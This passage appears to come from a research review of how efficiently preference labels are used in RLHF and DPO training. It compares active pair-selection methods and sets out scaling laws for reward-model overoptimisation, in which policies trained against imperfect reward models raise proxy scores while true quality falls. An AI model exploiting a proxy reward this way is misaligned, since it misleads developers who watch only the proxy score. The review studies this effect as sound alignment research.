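This is consistent with the success of uncertain pairs at Google DeepMind, where they trained only the reward model and made up a small part of the policy's own training. Most of the other pairs matched a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, much as DRTS does. Melikidze and colleagues didn't train a policy against the InfoMax reward model, so their results don't show that it would train one poorly.

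### Savings that depend on the use

DPO chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, a saving of at least five-sixths. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of only a third.

Even that smaller saving is uncertain. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the reward models improved by an average of 0.282 with DeltaUCB and 0.277 with DRTS, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs in the main test. The team tuned some settings separately for chatbots and reward models, which may explain part of the drop. The chatbot results held up better, with gains of 0.101 for DeltaUCB and 0.114 for DRTS, though about half of DRTS's gain in the main test came from the chat benchmark.

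DeltaQwen got the best average score with DPO without using any labels, which also weakens the case for careful label collection, at least for that algorithm. However, it did much worse with two other training algorithms, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best. DRTS and DeltaUCB also require answers from many models. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models stayed competitive with all 30, but a pool of the 15 largest did substantially worse because their answers were too similar in quality.

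### When more training makes the answers worse

A win rate or benchmark score describes a policy after a particular amount of training. Further training against an imperfect reward model can make the policy worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models to these labels, then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the smaller models.

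They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) between the optimised policy and the starting one. KL is zero if both policies give every answer the same probability, and grows as the optimised policy more often produces answers that were rare under the starting one. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the starting model generates n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. KL is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

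With d for the square root of KL, the average gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It falls back to zero, the level of the starting model, when d reaches 5. Meanwhile the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

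One of their prompts was a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. With ten answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored much higher than "A sponge" but the gold model scored much lower. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the gold score recovered with 30,000 answers, but the average over many prompts followed the curves.

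Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization.

### How labels move the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more labels raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training on the same labels repeatedly made little difference. A reward model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 reduced it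 to 0.655.

They couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, they argue that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Training a policy on comparisons can be thought of as picking the best item from a random collection. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten items is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help the policy choose an answer much better than the best of those.

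The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model and labels without random errors, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. For the larger reward models, log M fitted significantly worse than √(log M). The pattern held when random errors changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

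Because the curve is so flat, a small gain in improvement can amount to a large saving in labels. If improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 20,000 labels to 200,000 would raise it by only 11%. A method that produced 11% more improvement from the same 20,000 labels would therefore represent a tenfold saving. Matching a billion labels with a million would take 22% more improvement. These savings are real for anyone paying for labels, but they don't mean that the resulting chatbot is ten or a thousand times better.

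The formula also suggests that K, and so the amount of optimisation, should grow with log M. With a tenth of the labels, the KL should be about 2.3 lower, which means roughly a tenth as many candidates in best-of-n. However, the proof assumes that the pairs were chosen without any information about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive selection, human labels and actual policy training to future work.

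The √(log n) formula is also hard to reconcile with the thousandfold projection. At high win rates, the curve behind that projection implies that the reward gap over the starting model grows roughly with log n, which is faster than √(log n). If offline training slows down as the formula predicts, it might need more than a billion labels to reach the projected win rate. But the online method may slow down as well, and then a million labels wouldn't be enough for it to reach that win rate either.

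### Whether the savings survive harder optimisation

Collecting labels during training should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds on a simulated benchmark and found that over-optimisation tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. However, policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation under some methods of choosing each round's starting policy.

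The online method updates its reward model after every 64 labels, so it takes this approach almost as far as it can go. The judge's score fell as earlier online methods continued training, which looks like over-optimisation. But errors in the reward model were probably not the whole cause of this collapse, because the nudge prevented it by changing only the policy update.

Asghari and colleagues didn't test whether their reward model stays reliable under further optimisation. Labels and training increase together along their win-rate curves, so the curves can't show what happens when labelling stops and training continues. The method penalises the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent versions. Because that average also moves, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the starting model. Melikidze and colleagues mention over-optimisation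 as a risk but report no test of it.

Their pairs with large quality gaps could be a particular problem. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons of excellent answers with terrible ones may have learned little about ranking excellent answers, which it must do when a heavily optimised policy produces only high-scoring answers. Best-of-n sampling could test this without training more policies. Researchers could fit one reward model to 20,000 selected labels and another to 200,000 random ones, use each to pick the best of n answers for n up to several thousand, and compare the values of n at which the judge's scores peak. Both teams already have a judge that could score the answers.
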